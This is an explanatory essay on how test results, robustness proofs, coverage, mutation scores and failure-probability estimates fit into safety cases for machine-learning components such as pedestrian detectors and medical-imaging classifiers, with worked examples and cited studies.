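A proof of local robustness shows that a model's prediction stays the same when its input changes slightly, not that the prediction is correct. If a network classifies a tumour as "healthy", a verifier may prove that it makes the same mistake after every small change to the image. A model that labels every image "healthy" is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy counts only robust predictions that match the test labels, but specialists may dispute those labels.

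The correct answer may also change within the allowed distance. Suppose a faint lesion is ten brightness steps brighter than the tissue around it. A limit of 8/255 allows a change that darkens the lesion by five steps and brightens the tissue by five, which makes the lesion disappear. A proof that the model still reports a lesion after every allowed change would then prove that it gives the wrong answer after this one. The developer therefore needs a clinical reason for the limit as well as a technical one.

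Each proof covers one test image and the images that differ from it by at most a few brightness steps per pixel. The next patient's scan will differ from every test scan by far more than that, so no existing proof applies to it. A thousand such proofs cover only a sample of scans, so the developer still needs a statistical argument to draw conclusions about new patients.

Most accidents also involve changes outside the proved set, such as fog or a tilted camera. Some of the competition's benchmarks are meant to cover more realistic changes. One tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

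Another benchmark uses a second network that generates images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the distance and four that control the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the estimated distance stays close to the true one as those numbers vary. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. This approach can cover large changes to an image, but the proof applies only to images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a trailer with an unusual load if the generator can't produce one.

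### Can an assessor trust the verifier?

A verifier is also software and can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck placed second and had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The designers of the vision-transformer benchmark had already removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers.

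Rounding is another source of error. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers at every step. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose rounding problems, on which 3% of the verifiers' answers were wrong. The competition accepts a counterexample that breaks the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, and it does not penalise tools that claim a proof of the same property. On its 50 cruise-control questions, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck found 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least one question, yet neither lost points.

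The deployed software may also use less precise weights than the verified model. The camera software may resize or compress the image before the network receives it, so a small change at the lens could become a larger one at the network's input. The developer should verify the reduced-precision version and include the image processing where possible. Some researchers are developing verifiers that output each proof for a separate program to check. The competition's organisers hope to require this eventually, and it would help an assessor who can't inspect the verifier.

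### Proofs about planners and monitors

Formal verification can prove much more when engineers can specify what the system must do. They can write rules for a planner or a runtime monitor in terms of speeds, distances and battery levels, but nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, describe a ground vehicle that inspects a nuclear store. It visits four points in a fixed order, and a safety controller supervises it according to simple rules:

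- If the radiation dose exceeds a first threshold, slow down.
- If the dose exceeds a second threshold, stop and wait for recovery.
- If the battery falls below its limit, end the mission.
- In the first two situations, ignore commands from the operator or the navigation system.

Abeywickrama and colleagues use model checking, which examines every state that a model of the system can reach. A simplified version of their robot with four modes, three dose levels, two battery levels and four inspection points has at most 96 combinations. A program can check the rules in all of them, including combinations that a tester might not think to try. A second tool, PRISM, calculates the probability of outcomes such as an aborted mission. The researchers also built software that turns the PRISM results into part of a safety argument and updates it when the results change. The robot is a hypothetical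 example, so the work demonstrates the method more than the safety of a real machine.

Neural networks can also have written specifications if their inputs are physical quantities. For example, one ACAS Xu property is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Another set of competition problems concerns small networks that certify the safety of a controller. These networks have two to six inputs, such as position and speed, so the verifier can check the whole range of states, not just the neighbourhood of test points. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving six properties and finding counterexamples to the other six.

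A car could have a monitor that brakes whenever the nearest detected obstacle is within stopping distance:

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the distance is 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres. Engineers can prove that this rule prevents a collision with any stationary obstacle, at any speed, assuming that the brakes achieve that deceleration, the delay is no longer than stated, and the detector reports the obstacle in time.

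Brake tests can support the first assumption, and timing measurements can support the second. The third raises the problem of perception again, because the monitor will not brake for a pedestrian the detector misses. A probabilistic model can allow for missed detections, but it needs further assumptions. If the detector misses 5% of frames independently, it will miss five in a row about three times in ten million. If all five misses have the same cause, such as a half-hidden pedestrian, the probability could be close to 5%.

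## Why is no single measure enough?

Accuracy, coverage, mutation scores, attacks and proofs each provide a different kind of information, and only some of it is about the model.

| Measure | What it describes | Over which inputs | What it presupposes | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model | The test images | The test images resemble those in use and have correct labels | Errors in a group that is missing from the test set |
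| Coverage | The test set | The test images, sorted by neuron activity or by situation | The chosen neurons or situations matter for safety | Wrong answers on covered images, and situations that nobody listed |
| Mutation score | The test set | The test images, run on the original model and on faulty copies | The inserted faults resemble real ones | A weakness that the original and its mutants share |
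| Attack results | The model | The test images and the altered versions that the search tries | The search is strong and the limit on changes is realistic | Errors on images unlike the test images |
| Proof | The model | Every image within a small distance of a test image | The property is the right one and the verifier is correct | Errors on any image further away |

All five measures start from the test images, so a gap in those images can affect every row of the table.

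### A detector trained without wheelchair users

Suppose a developer trains a pedestrian detector on street images that happen to include no wheelchair users. The developer sets aside 10,000 of these images for testing, each showing one pedestrian, and gets excellent results:

- The detector finds 98% of the pedestrians.
- The test images activate 96% of the neurons.
- The test set kills 23 of 24 mutants.
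- An attack with a limit of 4/255 hides only 3% of the pedestrians that the detector had found.
- For every pedestrian found, a verifier proves that no change of up to 1/255 can hide them.

On the road, the same detector finds only 40% of wheelchair users, and none of the results gave any warning of this.

If the training and test images contain no wheelchair users, neuron coverage can still be high, because people on foot activate almost every neuron. The tests still detect the mutants, which are deliberately altered versions of the model, because they are worse at finding people on foot. Deleting wheelchair users from the training data can't produce a useful mutant, because there are none to delete. Adversarial attacks and robustness proofs don't reveal the gap either, because changing each pixel by four brightness steps can't turn a person on foot into a person in a wheelchair.

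The last four results all miss a serious weakness in the detector for the same reason, so having four is hardly better than having one. An assessor might mistake them for separate confirmations that the detector is safe. If they were independent and each had a 30% chance of missing the weakness, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081).

The numbers are invented, but the gap is realistic. *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset to Improve Traffic Safety* (Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues, 2023) describes pedestrians with mobility aids as highly underrepresented in common datasets, if they appear at all. *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (Ohn-Bar, 2023) reports that state-of-the-art perception models failed on people with mobility aids. According to *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026), widely used driving datasets such as KITTI and Cityscapes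 don't label pedestrians with mobility aids separately, so a developer can't count them from the labels.

Liu and colleagues collected more than 28,000 images of graduate students acting as people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. They filmed the students in one car park on a single day, using a camera on a four-metre pole. These images would fill the wheelchair column of a situation grid, but they are weak evidence about how a car's camera would handle real wheelchair users in traffic.

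Someone also has to think of adding that column. Hüger asked a language model to suggest risky conditions for pedestrian detection, so engineers would not overlook obvious ones. After a manual review, the trial used six conditions that simple software could tag, such as night, glare and crowds, but none concerned mobility aids.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, found a similar gap in a set of railway images. Their model marks the track in pictures taken from trains and trams. The images included 712 of the 714 possible pairs of listed labels, so coverage was 99.7%. This figure did not show that fog was missing, because the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. Adding artificial fog to the test images lowered the model's score, which measures how well the marked areas overlap with the true ones, from 57.68% to 43.87%.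 Real fog might have a larger or smaller effect.

### Groups hidden by an average

A good average can hide poor results for a group, even if the test set includes that group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studies a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The paper measures the model's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

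The model's overall AUC for detecting pneumothorax was 0.87, but 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had a chest drain, the usual treatment. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal, than on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

A second model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures were therefore 6% of all the fractures but about a third of the ones the model missed (roughly four of twelve). These numbers are small, although Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that the difference in detection rates is statistically significant. Doctors are also most likely to need help with subtle fractures.

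A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by looking through the model's errors. Developers can also list and label important groups in advance, or use software to sort images into clusters and compare their error rates. Clustering worked well for the chest X-rays, where 17% of the pneumothorax cases in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. It worked poorly on X-rays of bones and joints. Images with metal implants were much easier for the model than average, but the clusters barely separated them, with implants in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

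Work from 2026 suggests that the problem is still unsolved. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that dividing images by recorded attributes misses failures caused by unrecorded differences in the image signal. Clustering may miss them too, because the clusters are based on the network's internal features, and training encourages the network to ignore such differences. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that training methods designed to protect the worst-performing group usually assume that the developer can identify the groups. A hospital's records may lack the information needed to do that.

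### A change of hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained one model on images from two of the systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested it on new images from all three.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
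| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

The model did about as well in Indiana as at either of its own hospitals, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 does not show that it failed there. The 0.931 is misleading because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could identify which of these two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, so the pneumonia model could have used the same clues.

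To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues made training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the model did better on new images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

Some models performed worse at a new hospital. One trained only at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. But models did significantly better at their original hospital in only three of five comparisons. The Indiana results are also imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia.

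Performance can also differ within a single hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model for detecting COVID-19 on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on images collected up to February 2021 and 0.67 on a set that continued until January 2022. The later dates may not explain the whole gap, because the periods overlapped and the researchers investigated whether the original split of the data caused it.

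Attacks and proofs would be little help with either problem, because they stay close to the original test images.

### Fixed images and a moving car

Tests on a fixed set of images can also miss failures that develop over time. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three networks that steer a car directly from camera images. They tested each network in two ways, using 90 simulated scenarios.

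In the offline test, the network received a fixed sequence of images and passed if its average steering error was less than 2.5 degrees. In the online test, the network steered the simulated car and failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. The two limits are roughly equivalent, because steering 2.5 degrees off course at 30 km/h for 2.7 seconds moves a car about a metre sideways.

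| Network | Scenarios failed online | Of these, passed offline |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 of 90 | 40 |
| Chauffeur | 72 of 90 | 57 |
| Komanda | 76 of 90 | 53 |

The opposite disagreement, a pass online and a failure offline, occurred only twice in 270 comparisons, and both cases were close to the limits.

Small errors can add up when the network steers the car. In a fixed sequence, the next image shows the road from the correct position regardless of the network's last answer. In the simulation, a small steering error moves the car slightly off course, and the next image comes from that new position. In one scenario, the offline error was below one degree for every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

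Offline tests take much less computing time than online tests, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which offline tests would be enough. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation. Their best rule for predicting that the two kinds of test would agree was right only 71% of the time.

These networks failed at least 80% of the scenarios online, and a better network might show less disagreement. A pedestrian detector also doesn't steer the car, but a late detection delays braking, which changes the car's position and therefore the next image. Other parts of the car can reduce the effect of an error, as the memory for traffic signs does in some commercial cars. Borg and colleagues therefore tested SMIRK's complete braking system in simulation, in addition to testing its detector.

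### Would a large representative sample be enough?

Measuring accuracy on a large random sample of the images that the component will process in use would be simpler and would include wheelchair users, but the average could still hide how often the detector misses them. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, a random sample of 10,000 pedestrians includes about 50 wheelchair users, and the detector misses about 30 of them. Its overall detection rate is still 97.7%, compared with 98% on the original test set. A developer who looks only at the average will probably approve the detector, even though it misses wheelchair users 30 times as often as other pedestrians.

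Average accuracy can be enough only if the sample matches the operational profile, the labels are correct, and all errors cause similar harm. The acceptable error rate must also be high enough to measure, and the model and its surroundings must not change.

A program that flags blurred retinal photographs could come close to meeting these conditions. If it flags a sharp photograph, a nurse spends a minute taking another, and if it misses a blurred one, the specialist asks for a new photograph. The clinic can check a random sample every month and repeat the test whenever it buys a new camera. Measuring neuron coverage or proving robustness would add little.

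The most serious errors of a pedestrian detector or cancer classifier may be very rare, so a random test sample can miss them. If one pedestrian in 100,000 is carrying a mattress, a random sample of 10,000 pedestrians has about a 90% chance of including no such person. The sample needed to measure an error rate also grows as the acceptable rate falls. AMLAS recommends deliberately adding rare cases to verification data, but the data are then no longer the random sample needed to estimate an error rate this way.

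An average also gives every error the same weight. For the pneumothorax model, missing a treated case would count the same as missing an untreated one, although missing the untreated case is far more dangerous. Weighting errors by severity would help, but only if the developer has labelled which cases are severe.

Even a correct average may describe the wrong population. The pneumonia study's AUC of 0.931 was correct for the two hospitals combined, but a doctor at Mount Sinai needs to tell which Mount Sinai patients have pneumonia, and the AUC for those patients alone was 0.805. A random sample also describes only the period in which the developer collected it. If a hospital plans to replace its scanners next year, the developer cannot yet randomly sample the new images, but can test the model on images from the same type of scanner elsewhere and check its accuracy again once the new scanners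 are in use.

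## How are the results arranged in one argument?

The developer has to state in the safety case which claim each result supports and what else must be true for it to support that claim, because even a complete list of these results doesn't show on its own that the detector is safe.

Picardi, Paterson and colleagues offer a reusable pattern for arranging the results in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. The top claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements in the defined operating context, and the verification results support it directly. The developer then adds a separate "confidence argument" explaining why a reader should trust those results, and another for each of five items of context: the operating environment, the requirements, the model, the development data and the test data. For example, if earlier systems failed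 on pedestrians pushing bicycles, the developer requires enough images of them and analyses the data to show that they are not under-represented.

### The argument for a pedestrian detector

Here is a version for a pedestrian detector, with invented targets.

- Top claim: the detector meets its safety requirements throughout the operational design domain.
- Claim 1: its performance meets the requirement. Evidence: on images that the developers have never seen, it finds at least 95% of pedestrians within 50 metres, both overall and in each important group.
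- Claim 2: the tests are adequate. Evidence: situation coverage and the mutation score.
- Claim 3: its behaviour is stable near the tested inputs. Evidence: attacks, proofs, and tests with realistic noise and fog.

Each step also needs a justification, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call a side claim in their templates for autonomous systems. For claim 1, the side claims are that the images resemble those the system receives in use and that the labels are correct. Picardi and colleagues also insist that the evidence address the safety requirement itself, so a high average precision is not enough.

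Claim 2 is about the tests, so in the pattern it belongs to the confidence arguments for the test data and the verification results. It can strengthen or weaken claim 1 but never replace it. If a detector finds only 80% of pedestrians, a full situation grid and a perfect mutation score only increase confidence that the detector fails. The side claims are that the grid includes every factor that matters and that the mutants resemble real faults. Neuron coverage has at most a small role, in comparing the test images with the training images.

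Claim 3 extends claim 1 from the tested images to images that differ slightly from them. A successful attack is evidence against claim 3, and a failed attack is weak evidence for it. A proof is strong evidence, but only for changes within the limit it covers. The developer therefore needs a side claim that this limit corresponds to a real disturbance, such as sensor noise, and another that the verified network is the one in the car.

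Splitting the top claim into three requires a side claim that the three together are enough to support it. An assessor should probably reject that side claim here, because none of the three covers errors that build up as the car moves. The developer could add a fourth claim about the complete braking system, supported by simulated and real drives. Picardi and colleagues likewise treat the argument about the model as only one part of the argument about the system, alongside claims about integration, monitoring and updates.

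### Gates and weighted totals

The developer also needs a rule for combining the results into a decision. The rule could require the detector to meet every threshold, or it could add the results into a weighted total. The following invented example compares two detectors under both rules.

| Result | Threshold | Weight | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians found | 95% | 0.40 | 99% | 96% |
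| Wheelchair users found | 95% | 0.20 | 60% | 95% |
| Situation coverage | 90% | 0.15 | 100% | 90% |
| Mutation score | 80% | 0.10 | 98% | 80% |
| Pedestrians still found under attack | 70% | 0.15 | 90% | 70% |
| Weighted total | 89.0 | | 89.9 | 89.4 |

The pass mark for the total is 89.0, the score of a detector that exactly meets every threshold. Detector A passes with the higher total, although it misses four in ten wheelchair users. Under the gates, A fails and B passes.

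A loses 35 × 0.20 = 7 points for its low score on wheelchair users but gains 7.9 from its surplus on the other results. Its mutation score alone contributes 18 × 0.10 = 1.8 points, enough to offset a fall of nine percentage points in the share of wheelchair users detected. This makes no sense as a safety argument, because a better test set doesn't help anyone the detector misses. A larger weight for wheelchair users would expose this failure, but it would leave less weight for the other results and make failures there easier to hide.

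Taking the lowest score is more cautious than averaging. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* gives the example of two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 that vote on each answer. The minimum rule gives the pair 0.6, while an equally weighted average would give 0.7. Even 0.6 may be too high. Suppose each score is the share of images that model gets right, and a split vote counts as a failure. If the first model fails on 20% of images and the second on a different 40%, the pair is right on only 40%, so the developer should test the combination directly.

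Requiring a detector to pass a separate gate for each group can also reject one that is good enough. Suppose there are 12 groups, and a good enough detector has a 5% chance of failing any one gate because of an unlucky sample. If the samples are independent, it passes all 12 gates only 0.95¹² = 54% of the time. The remedy is to collect more images or build a detector with some margin, not to repeat the test until it passes.

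Trade-offs are legitimate in three situations. A developer can choose among detectors that have passed every gate, for example by preferring the one with fewer false alarms. A developer can also trade missed pedestrians against false braking after converting both into expected injuries, because they then share a unit. Finally, another part of the car can make up for a camera's weakness, as when a radar finds pedestrians in the dark. In that case, the engineers should lower the camera's pass threshold through the hazard analysis, supported by evidence that the radar works, before they see the camera's results. If they lower it afterwards, the assessor should ask whether they would have accepted the lower figure in advance.

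### Arguments with two legs

A developer can also support one claim with two separate lines of argument, or "legs", so that the claim may still be supported if one leg is wrong. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) mentions the safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. One leg was based on the quality of the design process and the other on an evaluation of the finished software.

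Suppose the two legs of the argument for the pedestrian detector are its results on held-out images and its results in a series of simulated drives, and each leg has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

Now suppose the simulator's scenes come from the same street recordings as the test images, and there is a 5% chance that these recordings are flawed in a way that ruins both legs. Each leg still has a 10% chance of being wrong overall, so its chance of being wrong when the recordings are sound is q, where

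0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.053

The chance that both legs are wrong is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

This is 5.3%, more than five times the figure for independent legs. Almost all of it comes from the shared flaw, so improving the simulator or adding test images from the same recordings would barely help. A second set of recordings from another city, labelled by another team, would help much more.

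Bloomfield and Littlewood separate doubt about the evidence from doubt about the assumptions behind it. In their example, each leg of the argument has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, and limited evidence leaves a 10% doubt even if the assumption is true. If a false assumption makes a leg worthless, the total doubt with one leg is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 19%, so confidence is 81%. With two legs, the doubt is at most 0.1 × (1 − r) + r, where r is the probability that both legs' assumptions are false.

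| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 81.0% |

In the last row, the two assumptions always fail together, so the second leg adds nothing. The figures never exceed 90% because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two sound legs are no more convincing than one.

A proof that a program is entirely free of faults can be a powerful second leg of a safety argument, alongside testing. If the proof gives 90% confidence, testing gives 81%, and their assumptions are independent, the combined confidence is 98.1%. A robustness proof for a pedestrian detector cannot raise confidence in this way, because it doesn't show that the detector will find the next pedestrian.

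Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an expert who judges a protection system from two legs of evidence, a proof that it meets its specification and a long run of tests without a failure. The expert may doubt both the specification and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each test result is correct. In one plausible case, each leg alone left a doubt of 12% and the two together left 4.5%, compared with the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give.

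In another case, the second leg made things worse. The claim was that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful proof | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

The proof and the tests each raise confidence on their own, but adding the proof to the tests lowers it. This expert thinks there is only about a 1% chance that the program is perfect even if the specification is correct, and assumes that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. A successful proof therefore raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to 3.7%, which increases the expert's doubt about the system.

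Passing tests can also lower confidence. In a third case, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered it from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the probability that the test oracle was faulty rose from 0.6% to 47%.

Littlewood and Wright searched for these cases by computer and take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. Some of the starting beliefs look odd, such as near certainty that the specification is right. The reasoning is sound, though, and would apply to a detector that found every pedestrian in 20,000 images, including small figures in the dark. Before trusting that result, an assessor should check whether a similar detector helped to label the images, since the two detectors could have missed the same people.

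### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step in the argument for it, may be false. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. A reviewer of the pedestrian detector might raise the following defeaters.

| Defeater | Claim | Type | Possible answer |
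|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses most wheelchair users at night | 1 | Rebutting | Retrain it, or exclude night driving |
| The developers chose this version after seeing its score on the test images | 1 | Undercutting | Test it again on new images |
| The grid has no place for people carrying large objects | 2 | Undercutting | Add the factor and collect images |
| The attack was too weak | 3 | Undercutting | Run a stronger, adaptive attack |
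| The car's software compresses images before detection | 3 | Undercutting | Repeat the tests and proofs with compression |

Each answer to an objection adds claims and evidence to the case. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a complete argument that the claim is false. Because this is a different task from checking the developer's reasoning, it may uncover problems that the developer's argument leaves out. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops with British defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany to find defeaters for their templates.

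Some doubt will remain after the review. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating how it affects overall confidence as a research topic, and in many situations reviewers simply judge whether the remaining doubts matter.

Independence matters for the tests too, and Picardi and colleagues would keep the verification images from the developers until the final model is ready.

### Nimrod, Leveson and the replies

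Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. In his 2009 inquiry report, Charles Haddon-Cave condemned the aircraft's safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that it was "a lamentable job from start to finish", which was full of errors, missed the main dangers and was essentially paperwork. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, the inquiry named the use of safety cases as a major factor in the accident. But Haddon-Cave also wrote that safety cases should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety", which reads more as a call to improve them than to abolish them.

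The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson is probably the best-known critic of the method itself. Her main objection is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A team that believes in its pedestrian detector could fill in every part of the pattern above without checking whether the detector recognizes wheelchair users. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

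Independent review may not solve the problem. A contributor to the System Safety mailing list (2014), who had written a paper against safety-case regulation in the United States, argued that reviewers suffer from the same confirmation bias and that regulators would need an impractical level of expertise. The contributor preferred prescriptive rules based on past experience. Peter Ladkin (2014) replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from this bias too. The question is a good one but doesn't settle the matter, because a checker with a fixed list of rules is harder to persuade than one who must judge a new argument. For machine learning, the harder problem with prescriptive rules is that there is little past experience to base them on.

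Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Offshore drilling is dangerous under any kind of regulation, so a comparison between industries can't separate the effect of safety cases from the danger of the work. A better test would compare similar sites, or the same sites before and after a change in regulation.

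Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers write them only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. On whether safety cases work and justify their cost, they reply that the same question is unanswered for most safety activities. The comparison is fair, but there is still little direct evidence that writing a safety case makes a system safer. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) adds that little was known even about what safety experts think of the benefits of such cases.

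The justification for the method therefore rests mainly on reasoning. An explicit argument lets critics challenge specific claims, but this is useful only if someone has the time, independence and authority to do so.

### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case describes one version of a system, but developers may retrain a detector many times. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research which found that updating safety cases is mostly manual, costly and prone to error, and that estimates of what a change affects tend to be too pessimistic. Their design for the nuclear inspection robot would attach a monitor to each claim that depends on conditions in use. If confidence in a claim fell below a set level, such as 0.95, the software would reopen the claim. After a change to the robot, the software would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would renew the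 evidence according to its cost and importance. They have built only the part used during design, and engineers still link some of the results by hand.

Xiaofei Zhao's prototype works inside the software that builds and releases a model. It stores each result as a record of the property, the measure, the value and the test conditions, with a digital fingerprint of the exact model. A new model needs new records, and the software blocks its release if any required result falls short. Lee and colleagues propose three tools: one for developers to build the case, one for regulators or accredited reviewers to check it, and a registry to preserve the approved versions.

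Software could rerun the pedestrian detector's tests, attacks and proofs after every retraining, which would keep a team from relying on a proof about old weights. The software can't check whether the situation grid still includes everything that matters on the road, so people must review the side claims.

Automatic gates also conflict with the rule that developers should not see the verification images. If the software tests a new version against the same images every week, the developers learn something about those images from each pass or fail. Suppose an inadequate detector has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the team submits 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The team should therefore use one set of images for the weekly tests and keep another for the final release decision.

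## Can the evidence be turned into a probability of failure?

A component's failure probability is the probability that it errs on the next input, or the next encounter, drawn from its operational profile. Engineers can put this number into the hazard analysis of a car or a clinic, which they can't do with a coverage score or a robustness proof.

The simplest way to calculate a probability of failure is to divide the inputs into groups, estimate how often each group occurs and how often the component fails in it, multiply the two estimates for each group, and add up the results. Here are some invented figures for a pedestrian detector.

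| Conditions | Share of use | Error rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Night, dry | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Night, rain | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0028 |

Rainy nights make up 1% of use but 36% of failures, so the total depends heavily on their share of use and the detector's error rate on them, both of which are hard to measure. If rainy nights made up 2% of use and days 89%, the total would rise to 0.0038 with no change to the detector. If the 10% error rate comes from ten errors in 100 images, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 18%, which puts the total between 0.0023 and 0.0036.

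### Dividing the inputs into cells

Dong and colleagues apply the same sum to thousands of very small groups, which they call cells:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ is the probability that the model misclassifies a random input, Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model misclassifies. The operational profile supplies Opᵢ, and robustness testing supplies λᵢ.

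They demonstrate the method on a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which a model classifies points in a square. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights.

1. Find the smallest distance between two recorded points with different labels, which is 0.004013. Make the cells slightly narrower than that, at 0.004, so that all the points in a cell should have the same correct label. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
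2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small smooth hill over every recorded point and adding up the hills.
3. Choose the correct label for each cell. A cell that contains recorded points takes their label. For an empty cell, the model classifies random points and its most common answer becomes the label. A cell with conflicting labels gets an error rate of 1.
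4. Classify random points in each labelled cell and count how many answers disagree with the label.
5. Add up the products and calculate the uncertainty of the total.

Images need a different version, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A second network compresses each image into 8 or 16 features, and the researchers estimate the operational profile from those. Each cell contains an image and every version of it that differs by no more than a fixed amount. The researchers test only a random sample of cells and take an average weighted by how common each cell is.

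The results differ greatly from the ordinary test error. The image results come from the 2021 preprint *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*.

| Data | Error on test data | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense training data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 0.047% |
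| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.54% | 31.5% |

If the test data follow the operational profile, the test error is an estimate of the failure probability, so the two columns should roughly agree. Dong and colleagues attribute the low figures for the points to the robustness of those models. Their way of labelling empty cells can hide errors, which may also lower the figures.

The CIFAR-10 figure is high because the method adds random noise to every pixel, of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 brightness steps out of 255. The figure is an error rate under heavy noise, so it applies to everyday use only if everyday images are that noisy. As in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability but raised the test error, here from 8.5% to 16.3%.

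The published uncertainty figures need care too. For the main example, the table gives an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899 at 97.5% confidence. According to the formula in the text, the bound should be the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, or about 0.0088. The printed bound is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation:

0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 = 0.004899

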